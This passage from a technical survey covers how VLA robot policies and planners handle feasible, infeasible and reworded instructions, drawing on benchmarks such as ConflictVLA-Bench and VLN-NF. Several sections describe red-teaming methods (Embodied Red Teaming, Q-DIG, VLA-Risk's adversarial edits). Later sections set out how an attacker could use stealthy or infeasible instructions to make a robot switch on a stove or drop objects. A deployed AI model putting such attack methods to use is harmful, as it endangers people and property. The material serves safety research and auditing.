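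Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) put four coloured cubes and four coloured plates in a simulated scene, which gives 16 combinations of cube and plate. They fine-tuned π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on the four combinations with matching colours, using 50 demonstrations of each. After standard fine-tuning of the whole model, success rates were about 99% to 100% on those four and 1% to 8% on the other twelve. A physical arm running π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching colours and 9 of 60 with mismatched colours. In one failure, the arm picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

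The researchers then trained the models on the same demonstrations with a different method, CRAFT, which pairs an image from one demonstration with an instruction for a combination that nobody demonstrated. No recording shows the right movement for that pair, but another recording shows the skill that the instruction calls for at that moment, such as placing a cube on the green plate. CRAFT trains the model's internal representation of the required skill until it produces the right movement in that other recording. Success on the twelve new combinations rose to between 64% and 84%, depending on the model, and to 43 of 60 on the physical arm.

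The tasks in a policy's training data are a poor guide to what it can do. Two copies of π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations differed by a factor of almost five on the physical arm.

### Affordance: usefulness times the chance of success

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" in 1966 for what an environment offers an animal. An affordance depends on both the animal and the environment. For example, a high shelf offers storage to an adult but not to a toddler. Roboticists use the word for what a robot can do in its present situation.

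Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, turned affordance into a number. They were working on a kitchen robot with a planner, and planners tend to propose sensible things that the robot cannot do. If a user reports a spilled drink, a language model may recommend a vacuum cleaner, which is useless advice if the kitchen has none or the robot cannot operate one. Their system, SayCan, has a fixed list of skills with short descriptions, such as "pick up the sponge", and gives each skill a score:

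score = (usefulness for the request) × (chance of succeeding from the current state).

A skill's usefulness is the probability the language model assigns to its description as the next step. Its chance of success comes from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to predict future reward. The reward is 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of success. The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, adds it to the list of steps taken and scores all the skills again.

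The multiplication assumes that a failed skill contributes nothing to the request and that a successful one contributes with a probability equal to its usefulness.

Suppose that a user has spilled a drink and the sponge is in a closed cupboard. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
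| Pick up the paper towel | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The robot picks up the paper towel, although the language model rates the sponge higher. If somebody puts the sponge on the counter and its chance of success rises to 0.9, its score becomes 0.54 and the robot picks it up instead. The request and the language model's ratings are the same in both cases.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and had people judge the plans. SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions, compared with 67% when the robot used only the usefulness rating and ignored the chance of success. As one would expect, the gap was widest for instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, such as a request to put a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned 7 of these 11 instructions correctly (64%), compared with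 2 (18%) for the usefulness rating alone, though 11 is a small sample.

SayCan's estimates of a skill's chance of success were often wrong and accounted for 35% of its errors. The language model accounted for the rest. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

SayCan also looks only one skill ahead. To put the bowl in the top drawer, the robot has to open the drawer before it picks up the bowl. If it picks up the bowl first, the grasp may well succeed, but the gripper is no longer free to open the drawer. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for VLA policies by scoring each candidate movement on its "feasible-future mass", a weighted measure of the ways the same policy could still complete the task safely. This mass can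 be zero even when the movement is harmless and likely under the policy.

Unlike SayCan, most VLA policies do not estimate an action's chance of success. *PhysReflect-VLA* (2026) points out that they produce movements without explicitly checking whether the resulting change is physically possible. Some developers have put such a check into a separate model. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) describes one that learns, among other things, to predict whether an action will succeed in the current situation.

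A planner that sends sub-instructions to a VLA policy also needs to know when they are feasible. *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the planner examples of the commands that the policy saw in training. The planner can learn from them what style of command the policy can follow, but not when a given command is feasible. For example, "Open the top drawer" is in the right style even when something is blocking the drawer.

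### How researchers test for feasibility

Researchers who attack or audit VLA policies need to know which instructions are feasible, because a robot's failure at an impossible task doesn't reveal a weakness in its policy. They have defined feasibility precisely in at least three ways.

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, define a set of feasible instructions before running the robot. Each instruction's task must be achievable in the current environment and be among the tasks the robot has trained on. They give a vision-language model a picture of the scene and a short task name, such as "turn off light", and ask it for varied instructions for that task. This takes little effort, and the benchmark already provides much of the evidence that a task is feasible. If its demonstrations show the same robot turning off the same light,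 then the light is present, the task is physically possible, and the robot's body is capable of it.

The picture and the task name provide little evidence of competence, because a policy can train on a task and still do it badly from some starting positions. The method also relies on the vision-language model to preserve the task when it rewords an instruction. In one published example, the benchmark's instruction is to slide a pink block to the left, and the model changes this to moving it to the left side of the table, which replaces a direction with a destination. If the policy fails after such a change, the cause may be the new wording or a change in the task itself.

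Puthumanaillam and colleagues instead test feasibility by running the robot. Before attacking a policy, they openly instruct it to do what the attacker wants, in the same scene and from the same starting state, and check whether the final state meets the attacker's goal. This tests all four levels at once. The target-feasible rate, which is the share of episodes that pass, ranged from 69.4% for OpenVLA to 94.8% for OpenVLA-OFT.

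A pass shows that the policy can do the task, but one pass is weak evidence of how often it will succeed. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time will pass a single-rollout test 30% of the time, but it will pass 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) if the testers allow five independent attempts and count any success. A failure doesn't prove that the policy can't do the task. π0 would usually fail this test on Li's tasks, though it can complete most of them when somebody switches the instruction halfway. The test covers only the final state, so testers also need to check that the attacker's goal was not already met at the start.

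The rate depends heavily on which targets the researchers choose. OpenVLA-OFT reached 94.8% here, but it completed only 1% of Li's recombined tasks and 0.4% of Fang and colleagues' new tasks in familiar scenes. A target-feasible rate therefore applies only to the targets tested and can't be generalized to everything the scene permits.

Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, look for instructions near the edge of what the policy can handle. If p is the success rate for an instruction over several rollouts, they score the instruction by

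J = p(1 − p).

The score peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose it over the plain failure rate because searching for maximum failure tends to produce bizarre sentences that no user would write. Occasional success shows that the policy is able to carry out the instruction.

Hopeless and easy instructions both score zero, and success rates of 10% and 90% both score 0.09, so the score is a poor test of infeasibility. An intermediate rate can also be misleading. Suppose a policy always succeeds when the bowl starts on the left and always fails when it starts on the right. Averaged over both positions, the instruction gets the highest possible score, although neither starting state is near the limit of the policy's ability.

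### Plausible, harmful, permitted and stealthy instructions

An instruction is plausible if a sensible person might give it in that situation. Using the vacuum cleaner on a spill was plausible but infeasible. An instruction that nobody would expect to work can also stand for a feasible task. Li converted some of π0's internal vectors back into text and got unreadable strings. Given these strings as instructions, π0 completed about 70% of the LIBERO-Spatial tasks.

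An instruction's harmfulness depends on how the outcome affects people and property. Switching on the stove, one of the ten demonstrated tasks, is normally harmless. If the packet of cream cheese is on the stove, following the same instruction may start a fire, but the instruction is just as feasible. Throwing the wine bottle through a window would be harmful, but the robot can't do it in this scene because there is no window.

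Whoever is responsible for the robot decides what it is permitted to do. A restaurant might forbid its robot to touch alcohol. Putting the wine bottle on the rack would then be feasible and harmless but forbidden. The owner may also permit things the robot cannot do, such as putting the mug in the microwave.

Stealth depends on whether someone reading the instruction would notice the attack. An attacker who wants the bowl on the plate could write "put the bowl on the plate", which is feasible but reveals the attack to anyone who reads it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues treat stealth as a separate condition, which requires the altered text to still read as the user's command and not mention the attacker's goal. Their feasibility test states the goal openly, so it shows that the policy can do the task but not that a disguised instruction will trigger it.

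Attackers and defenders care about different combinations of harm, feasibility and stealth. An attacker who wants the robot to cause a particular harm needs an instruction that is harmful and feasible, and perhaps stealthy. A text-only filter can flag instructions that sound harmful, but it would miss an instruction to put the cream cheese on the stove, which sounds harmless.

### Why a yes-or-no answer needs a threshold

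Policies don't divide tasks neatly into those they can do and those they cannot. What researchers can measure is a probability,

P(s, R, Π, τ) = the chance that the success predicate holds at the end,

given the starting scene s, the robot R, the policy Π and the instruction τ. Each of the four can change the answer while the others stay fixed. Moving the target objects took Li's policies from near-perfect scores to zero. A second arm would make it possible to lift the bowl and the bottle together. A different training method took π0.5 from 9 to 43 successes in 60.

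Wording can matter as much as any of these. Srikanth and colleagues tested one policy on a physical arm with five wordings of the instruction to push a Coca-Cola can. The arm succeeded 9, 0, 8, 5 and 10 times out of 10. Someone who tried only the second wording would have concluded that the robot could not push the can.

Because competence assumes wording that the policy handles well, the feasibility of a task should depend on the best result over a stated set of wordings W. The task is feasible at threshold θ if

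max P(s, R, Π, τ) ≥ θ, taken over all τ in W.

When testers compare several wordings, the highest measured rate is usually a little too high, because it is partly due to luck. They can correct for this by testing that wording again on fresh trials.

The choice of the threshold θ hardly matters for the first three levels. The chance of putting an absent mug in an absent microwave is zero, so the instruction is infeasible at any threshold. At the level of competence, the choice often determines whether an instruction is labeled feasible. The robot in SayCan completed a third of its drawer requests, so these are feasible at a threshold of 25% and infeasible at 50%.

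The right threshold for the success rate depends on the purpose. A household that wants its table cleared every evening may need 95%. An attacker who can retry unnoticed can manage with a much lower rate, because a task that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If failed attempts alert someone, the attacker needs a higher rate.

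A low success-rate threshold takes more trials to check. If a policy fails ten out of ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After fifty failures in fifty trials, that limit falls to about 6%.

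## What policies do with instructions they cannot carry out

A VLA policy returns motion commands every time the control software queries it, whether or not the instruction is feasible. To stay still, it has to return a command that requests no change in the gripper's position. Such commands are rare in the training data because the demonstrations show people carrying out tasks. Most policies also have no way to report a problem in words.

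### Five responses and the harm each could do

Suppose somebody tells the robot at the LIBERO-Goal table to put the mug on the plate, although there is no mug.

| Response | What the robot might do | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Report that there is no mug, or hold its position because there is none | Little, if it stops safely |
| Staying still | Not move, for whatever reason | Little, but the user doesn't learn what went wrong |
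| Moving aimlessly | Wave the gripper over the table | It may knock over the wine bottle |
| Performing a familiar task | Switch on the stove | It completes an action that nobody requested |
| Acting on a substitute object | Put the wine bottle on the plate | The action may be unsafe for that object |

A robot that abstains can look the same on video as one that stays still for another reason. A robot abstains only if the problem with the instruction stops it from acting, so researchers need to check that it would have acted on a feasible version of the instruction.

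The most serious harm is likely to occur when the robot performs a familiar task instead or uses a substitute object, because it then competently does the wrong thing. *VLA-Risk*, an anonymous paper labelled as under review at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, gives the example of a robot told to put a glass cup in the dishwasher when only a paper cup is available. Loading the paper cup may jam or damage the dishwasher.

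A robot that stops partway through a task can still cause harm. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained policies to suppress a prohibited task. They let the original policy begin the task and then handed control to the retrained one. Some retrained policies left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding. The same could happen if a task became infeasible halfway, for example because somebody took the plate away while the robot was holding the bowl.

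Policies act by default rather than staying still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes tests of π0.5 and two versions of GR00T N1.7 with empty, neutral and nonsensical inputs. An episode counted as a "non-start" if the robot touched nothing, completed no task and moved its arm no more than 5 centimetres. None of the three models produced a non-start. One of the GR00T models completed a task in more than 60% of the episodes in which nobody had specified one.

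### Instructions with a false or impossible premise

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) ran complete policies in simulation on instructions that no robot could carry out as written. They altered LIBERO's instructions in four ways and left the scenes unchanged. These examples for the LIBERO-Goal table illustrate the four kinds of alteration but don't come from the benchmark.

- Conflict within the instruction: "put the bowl on the plate without moving the bowl".
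- Object grounding: "put the mug on the plate", when there is no mug.
- Spatial relation: "take the bowl out of the top drawer and put it on the plate", when the bowl is on the table.
- Physical feasibility: "put the cabinet in the bowl".

In their definition, an instruction x is in conflict with a scene E and starting state s₀ if no possible execution satisfies every condition in

P(x) ∪ W(E, s₀) ∪ C(E),

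where P contains what the instruction assumes and demands, W the facts of the starting scene, and C the physical constraints. This mainly covers the levels of presence and physical possibility.

Hou and colleagues built each case by extracting the objects and goal from a LIBERO task file and changing the instruction so that at least one of its premises was false. The cases involve one or more manipulation steps. The researchers inspected every case by hand and kept 1,413. They ran each case from five starting states, with and without an added prompt to check the premises, which gave 14,130 conflict rollouts for each of eight models. They paired each conflict rollout with a rollout of the same model from the same starting state, using the valid original instruction.

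The table gives the share of rollouts that achieved the original goal without the added prompt.

| Model | Valid instruction | All conflicts | Within instruction | Object grounding | Spatial relation | Physical feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 12.1% | 16.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 84.5% | 79.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 74.5% | 66.0% | 40.1% | 49.4% |
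| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 45.5% | 45.2% | 68.6% | 20.8% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 93.8% | 76.8% | 79.4% | 59.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 78.8% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 81.9% | 76.4% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 71.5% | 60.2% | 52.2% | 54.0% |

Seven of the eight models thus performed the scene's familiar task in 45% to 77% of rollouts. In the object-grounding family, this often means also acting on a substitute object. For example, if the original task was to put the bowl on the plate, a robot asked to move a missing mug may put the bowl there instead. Completing the original goal is less clearly a mistake when the instruction contradicts itself, because the robot may have done the half that was possible. Still, π0.5 achieved the original goal almost as often with contradictory instructions as with valid ones.

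### Failing at a task without giving up on it

A robot that doesn't achieve the original goal may still have attempted it. Hou and colleagues examined the pairs in which a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the conflicting one. They first compared how much closer the gripper came to the original object in each rollout. If it moved 30 centimetres closer with the valid instruction and 21 centimetres closer with the conflicting one, the ratio is 0.7. The models' average ratios ranged from 0.59 for π0.5 to 0.74 for π0-FAST, so with the conflicting instruction the gripper covered, on average, more than half the distance it covered with the valid one, towards an object it then failed to handle correctly.

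They also compared the gripper's path over the first 20 actions, using

similarity = exp(−D / (σL)).

D is the total distance between matched points on the two paths, L is the number of matches and σ is 10 centimetres. An average gap of 3 centimetres gives a similarity of 0.74. Among the failures, the models' average similarities were between 0.65 and 0.85. Similarity is weaker evidence than the approach ratio because both rollouts start from the same position, so the early parts of their paths are similar whatever the policy does next.

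A third measure is how much smaller the motion commands became, from 0 for no reduction to 1 for no movement. Among the failures, it averaged 0.13 for π0 and 0.37 for OpenVLA, with the other models in between. Because scores cannot fall below 0, the arm stayed still throughout in at most 13% of π0's failures and 37% of OpenVLA's.

Hou and colleagues call the overall pattern "failed persistence" and note that it does not describe every failure. They don't report how often each of the five responses occurred, and their averages cannot distinguish aimless movement from a reach towards something else. Hand labelling can make that distinction. In Chen and colleagues' labelled videos of altered instructions and scenes, π0.5 nearly always made a coherent movement.

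The prompt to check the premises did not help consistently. With it, OpenVLA achieved the original goal 5.4 percentage points less often under conflicting instructions, but its success with valid instructions fell by 20.2 points. For π0-FAST, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points. The extra words seem to have disrupted these policies whether or not the instruction was valid. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* reports a similar problem with a prefix to the instruction, which policies used to choose a task rather than to decide whether to act.

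### Small edits that make an instruction impossible

*VLA-Risk* tests three kinds of instructions that a robot cannot carry out. The first gives an object contradictory attributes, such as a "red blue cup". The second requests an impossible action, such as moving a drawer upward. The third requests incompatible spatial relations, such as placing a block to the left and to the right at the same time. GPT-5 wrote candidate instructions that changed no more than 10% of the original wording, and *VLA-Risk* kept those with the highest attack success rate.

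| OpenVLA on LIBERO | Original instruction | Edited instruction | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory attributes | 72.5% | 55.0% | 75.9% |
| Impossible action | 57.5% | 46.5% | 80.9% |
| Inconsistent spatial relations | 82.0% | 71.0% | 86.6% |

The attack success rate here is the success rate with the edited instruction divided by the success rate with the original, so an edit that had no effect on the robot would score 100%. The figure measures how often the policy continues despite the contradiction, and selecting the highest-scoring edits raises it. This probably helps explain why OpenVLA kept at least three quarters of its success rate here but less than a third in ConflictVLA-Bench, where the changes to the instructions were often larger.

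The paper's headline rate of 64% for instruction attacks is harder to interpret because it averages the robot results with tests of a driving model. A high score in the robot tests means that behaviour stayed the same, while an attack on the driving model succeeds if the edited instruction makes the predicted route worse by more than a set amount.

### Abstention in planners

In a robot with a planner, the planner could abstain before any instruction reaches the policy. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether planners do this. They gave vision-language models a photograph and an instruction and asked for a response in words. No robot moved, so the results do not cover complete robot policies.

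The researchers collected 1,250 images from five datasets. A vision-language model listed the objects visible in each image, with details such as their size and state, and named some objects that were absent. The researchers then applied fixed rules to these lists to generate unsuitable instructions. For example, if a list contained two red bowls, a template could produce the ambiguous instruction "pick up the red bowl". This method makes every case easy to trace, but mistakes in the lists carry over into the instructions.

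The table lists the eight categories with the abstention rate averaged over six planners.

| Category | Example | Instructions | Average abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | Hand over a rubber duck when none is visible | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Ambiguous referent | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 420 | 2.6% |
| Subjective intent | Hand over the user's favourite drink | 242 | 25.0% |
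| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| Physical infeasibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9.3% |
| Missing capability | Judge whether an orange smells bad | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Contradictory instructions | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7% |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 11.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5%. These totals include abstentions on ambiguous, underspecified or subjective instructions, which make up nearly a third of the set. The robot could carry out a reasonable interpretation of these but ought to ask first. Only 50 instructions test physical infeasibility in the narrow sense.

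More reasoning did not make abstention more likely. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning turned off and 9.8% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues also had a language model sort GPT-5.4's failures by type. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one plausible target without asking. In another 430, it invented a target that the image did not support. If a policy carried out these plans, the robot would often act on a substitute object.

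The low rates partly reflect the default prompt, which told each planner to respond with what it would do to complete the task. When the researchers added an explicit policy on abstaining and some examples, the rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Every instruction in the sample called for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. Testing the new prompt on valid requests would show whether it also makes planners refuse those.

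Planners respond much more strongly to such prompts than the policies in ConflictVLA-Bench do. The difference makes sense because planners still produce language and can follow a rule about when to act, while fine-tuning on demonstrations trains policies to turn each instruction into movement.

### When the robot has to search first

A robot that moves through a building may have to search before it can tell that an object is missing, so abstaining too early can be as wrong as not abstaining at all.

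*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how a navigation agent handles instructions it cannot carry out. The software agent moves between viewpoints in scans of real buildings and receives instructions such as "water the plant under the window" in a particular room. For each valid instruction, a language model wrote a counterpart naming a plausible object that was not in that room, and an image detector checked every view of the room for it. A manual audit of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2% of those. The agent has to reach the right room, search it, and report either the object or "not found".

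Su and colleagues first added "not found" to the possible outputs of DUET, an existing navigation model, and trained it to imitate reference searches. The model tended to stop searching too soon. A search can reasonably follow many routes, and the demonstrations don't explicitly mark when the agent has searched enough, so the model can learn to output "not found" without learning how much to search first. Small mistakes also take an imitation-trained agent to viewpoints outside the reference routes, where its decisions are less reliable and lead to further mistakes.

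The main score penalises this. For each episode, it multiplies

(reached the room) × (right decision) × (share of the room's objects seen) × min(ℓ/p, p/ℓ),

where p is the length of the agent's search and ℓ that of the reference search. Reaching the room and making the right decision each count as 1 or 0. An agent that correctly reports "not found" after half the reference distance gets at most half marks, as does one that wanders for twice the distance.

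DUET reached the right room in 53.8% of episodes and did so while also making the right decision in 33.8%, but its main score was only 4.2%. Su and colleagues' own system, ROAM, uses a trained navigator to find the room and a language model to direct the search. With GPT-3.5, ROAM's main score was 6.1%. It reached the right room in 58.6% of episodes and did so while also making the right decision in 37.6%.

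Once in the right room, DUET decided correctly about 63% of the time and this version of ROAM about 64%, so most of ROAM's advantage came from finding the room and searching it more thoroughly. Half the instructions were valid, so guessing would be right about half the time. A version of ROAM with GPT-4o made the right decision in the right room more often, in 41.4% of all episodes, but it searched more than twice as far as the GPT-3.5 version and scored 5.6%.

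ROAM also reported "not found" when the object was there. Failure to reach the room caused 55.7% of these errors, problems recognising the object caused 31.0%, and poor control of the search caused the rest.

### Training policies to reject impossible requests

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a VLA policy to detect instructions that refer to absent objects or conditions and to respond with a clarification or correction. They report that their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, improved detection accuracy by 58.89% over baselines and increased successful responses to false-premise instructions by 27.89%. Neither figure measures how often the policy rejects valid requests, which matters in a household where most requests are valid. If 2% of requests are impossible and a robot rejects 5% of the valid ones, it will reject more than twice as many valid requests as impossible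 ones.

Other researchers have trained policies to stay still or added a mechanism that makes them do so. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* reports on a gate that makes the arm hold its position when the input specifies no task. The gate worked on five of six models. On the sixth, it let through 10.5% of episodes with the input "do something" and 34.0% with "xxx", and the robot completed a task in most of the episodes it let through. Fine-tuning a model to take no action on such inputs also prevented it from completing tasks. Both methods address missing instructions, which are easier to recognise than infeasible ones because the words alone are enough to identify them.

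Liu, Wang and colleagues' work on prohibited tasks provides the clearest measurements of the drawbacks of training a policy to refuse tasks. Their method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation, takes demonstrations of a prohibited task and replaces each recorded movement with a command to keep the arm and gripper as they are. The policy trains on these altered demonstrations together with the original demonstrations of permitted tasks. The researchers tested the method on OpenVLA-OFT by letting the original policy start the prohibited task before the retrained policy took over.

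| LIBERO suite | Training | Completes prohibited task | Succeeds at permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | None added | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Spatial | Holding only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spatial | Holding and permitted tasks | 3.4% | 96.9% |
| Object | None added | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| Object | Holding only | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Object | Holding and permitted tasks | 0.3% | 93.1% |

Training on holding alone made the robot useless, while the combined training lowered performance on permitted tasks by only one or two percentage points. The full method also had no recorded drops or other physical incidents. Some competing methods left the stove off when they controlled the robot from the start but switched it on in every episode when they took over midway.

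These results may not carry over to infeasible instructions. The policy learned to hold for a task the researchers had chosen and had demonstrations for, whereas people can phrase impossible requests in endless ways. Holding is also not always safe, such as when the robot is tilting an open bottle. The researchers first tested a scripted hold and applied their method only to tasks where the hold prevented completion without causing an incident.

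### What an attacker gets from an infeasible instruction

An attacker who can write a robot's instructions can make it move by asking for something it cannot do, but the movement depends largely on the policy's training and the scene, and the attacker may control neither. In ConflictVLA-Bench, the robot often completed or began the scene's original task. In LIBERO-PRO's missing-object test, the arm reached for the empty spot where the salad dressing had been.

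None of these tests involved an attacker aiming for a particular outcome, so they support this conclusion only indirectly. An attacker with a copy of the policy could try many infeasible instructions until one reliably made the robot switch on the stove. The instruction would be infeasible as worded, but the scene permits switching on the stove and the policy can do it. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the robot's work does not need to control the outcome, since a dropped bottle or a wasted minute may be enough.

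## Feasible instructions that policies fail to follow

To blame a robot's failure on the wording of an instruction, a tester has to keep the task, the scene and the policy fixed and change only the words. If S(τ) is the success rate with instruction τ, and τ₀ is a wording that the policy handles well, then the loss caused by a new wording τ₁ of the same task is

S(τ₀) − S(τ₁).

If a task is impossible, S and the loss are both zero for every wording, so testers who study wording use only feasible tasks.

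### Competence at a task and competence at a wording

Rewording an instruction can make a policy fail almost every time. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) ran π0.5 in LIBERO on 50 object layouts per wording. The robot turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" always worked, while "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. The policy can clearly operate the stove, but its success depends on the wording, and a user would have trouble guessing which wordings work.

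Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for π0 and by 56 for π0.5. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised it by 44 points. Adding the word "purple" to an instruction about an eggplant raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Watts and Cui searched for such pairs of instructions without correcting for the number they tried, and they estimate that about 21 of the 426 pairs tested on π0.5 would look significant by chance. But chance cannot plausibly explain a difference between 100% and 2%.

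They also searched for the best wording of each task, which is close to the earlier definition of feasibility, and retested the winning phrases to make sure luck had not inflated the results. On 12 simulated tasks, π0 did 21 points worse when the instruction named things missing from its training language than when all the nouns were familiar. With the best wording for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points, so most of it came from the phrasing rather than a lack of skill.

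The same search helped π0.5 less. On LIBERO tasks outside its fine-tuning data, the best wordings raised its success rate from 52% to 66%, compared with 99% on tasks it had trained on. None of the wordings tested closed that gap, so the policy probably does lack some of the skills those tasks require.

### Embodied Red Teaming

Red teaming means searching on purpose for inputs that make a system fail, so that its developers can measure and repair the failures. Karnik and colleagues brought it to language-controlled robots in 2024 with Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), which looks for a set of instructions c₁ to c_N that

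minimises Σ R(π, c_i) − Div({c₁, …, c_N}), with every c_i in the feasible set.

R is the policy's success rate with an instruction, and Div measures how much the instructions differ from one another. Without Div, the search could return N near-copies of a single instruction with a low success rate. The search is limited to the feasible set because it could otherwise return N impossible requests, each with a success rate of zero.

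A picture of the scene and a short task name define which instructions are feasible. Given both, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes five candidate sets of instructions, and ERT keeps the most varied set. The robot then attempts each instruction, and ERT adds the ones it fails to GPT-4o's prompt as examples for the next round. GPT-4o needs this feedback to find harder instructions because it has no advance information about which ones a particular robot will fail.

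Karnik and colleagues mainly tested 3D-Diffuser, a policy with about 200 million parameters. On CALVIN, its success rate fell from 90% with the benchmark's instructions to 53% with ERT's. On RLBench, another simulated benchmark, it fell from 79% to 3%, even without feedback rounds. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coca-Cola can in SimplerEnv fell from 76.0% to 30.8%. A second policy, GR-1, also failed to follow many of the CALVIN instructions that 3D-Diffuser failed to follow.

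Karnik and colleagues suspect that the result on RLBench was so much worse than on CALVIN because RLBench's training instructions come from templates, while people wrote CALVIN's. The benchmarks also have different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the language.

### Whether the new instructions kept the task

Karnik and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write instructions that correctly described the given task, but they report no separate check that it did. The success predicate is still the original task's, so if GPT-4o writes an instruction for a different task and the robot follows it, the robot fails the test.

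In at least one case, an instruction may have drifted to a different task. The paper's list of the hardest instructions for pushing something into a drawer includes one that tells the robot to find the drawer and open it fully. A robot that did exactly that would score zero. Elsewhere the paper assigns the same instruction to the drawer-opening task, so the list may contain a labelling error. Still, the feedback loop makes drift more likely, because instructions for the wrong task tend to fail, and failed instructions become the examples for the next round.

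A rough calculation shows how much drift would be needed to explain the results. Suppose that a share q of the instructions describe another task and always fail, and that the rest succeed at the same rate as the original wording, S₀. The measured success rate is then (1 − q)S₀. For drift alone to explain the drop in success, q would have to be 41% on CALVIN, 59% for OpenVLA and 96% on RLBench.

Drift on roughly the CALVIN scale is conceivable even when researchers take precautions. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to paraphrase LIBERO's instructions while preserving every object, spatial relation and goal. A second model checked each paraphrase, and a similarity threshold removed those that differed too much from the originals. One of the researchers then read the 240 surviving paraphrases used in the study and judged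 that 78, nearly a third, changed the task.

One person made that judgment, knowing the study's hypotheses. When the team reran the analysis with only the paraphrases judged equivalent, every loss stayed within its original 95% interval, so drift in meaning was common but did not cause the results. ERT has no comparable check. Its RLBench result is too large for drift to explain, but part of its drop on CALVIN could come from instructions that described a different task.

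### Searching for wordings that sometimes work

Q-DIG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Instruction Generation), a search method from Srikanth and colleagues, uses the p(1 − p) score described earlier. The score is 0.25 for a wording that works half the time and zero for one that always or never works.

A positive score means the robot met the task's predicate at least once, which gives Q-DIG a partial check on feasibility that ERT lacks. The check is partial because a policy can complete the scene's usual task while ignoring the instruction. Srikanth and colleagues found that their policies solved the tasks in several LIBERO suites from the images alone, so they used LIBERO-Goal.

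Q-DIG has a slot for one instruction in each of eight styles, including slang, rare words, added adverbs and step-by-step directions. A vision-language model rewrites a stored instruction in a chosen style, the robot attempts it several times, and the new version replaces the stored one if it scores higher. Any instruction can fill an empty slot, even one that scores zero. On LIBERO, Q-DIG filled 97% of the slots, compared with 36% for plain rephrasing and 33% for ERT, though neither of those methods targets these styles.

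To find out whether people would talk like this, the researchers showed 40 participants before-and-after pictures of five tasks, with one instruction from each method, and asked them to rank the three instructions by how human they sounded. The average rank was 1.67 for Q-DIG, 2.10 for plain rephrasing and 2.24 for ERT, where 1 is best. When participants rated each instruction separately on a seven-point scale, Q-DIG scored about a point higher than ERT, but its lead over plain rephrasing was not statistically significant. The study did not set out to measure whether the instructions described the right task, which even a natural-sounding instruction can fail to do.

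### A wording that failed ten times out of ten

In the physical-robot trials with the Coca-Cola can, one wording never worked. It asked for the same push in stiff, formal language, without the words "push" or "Coke". Srikanth and colleagues also tried it in simulation, and again on the physical arm after fine-tuning the policy on other Q-DIG instructions.

| Wording and setting | Successes | p(1 − p) |
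|---|---|---|
| Original wording, physical arm | 9 of 10 | 0.09 |
| Formal wording, simulation | 4 of 10 | 0.24 |
| Formal wording, physical arm | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Formal wording, physical arm, after fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |

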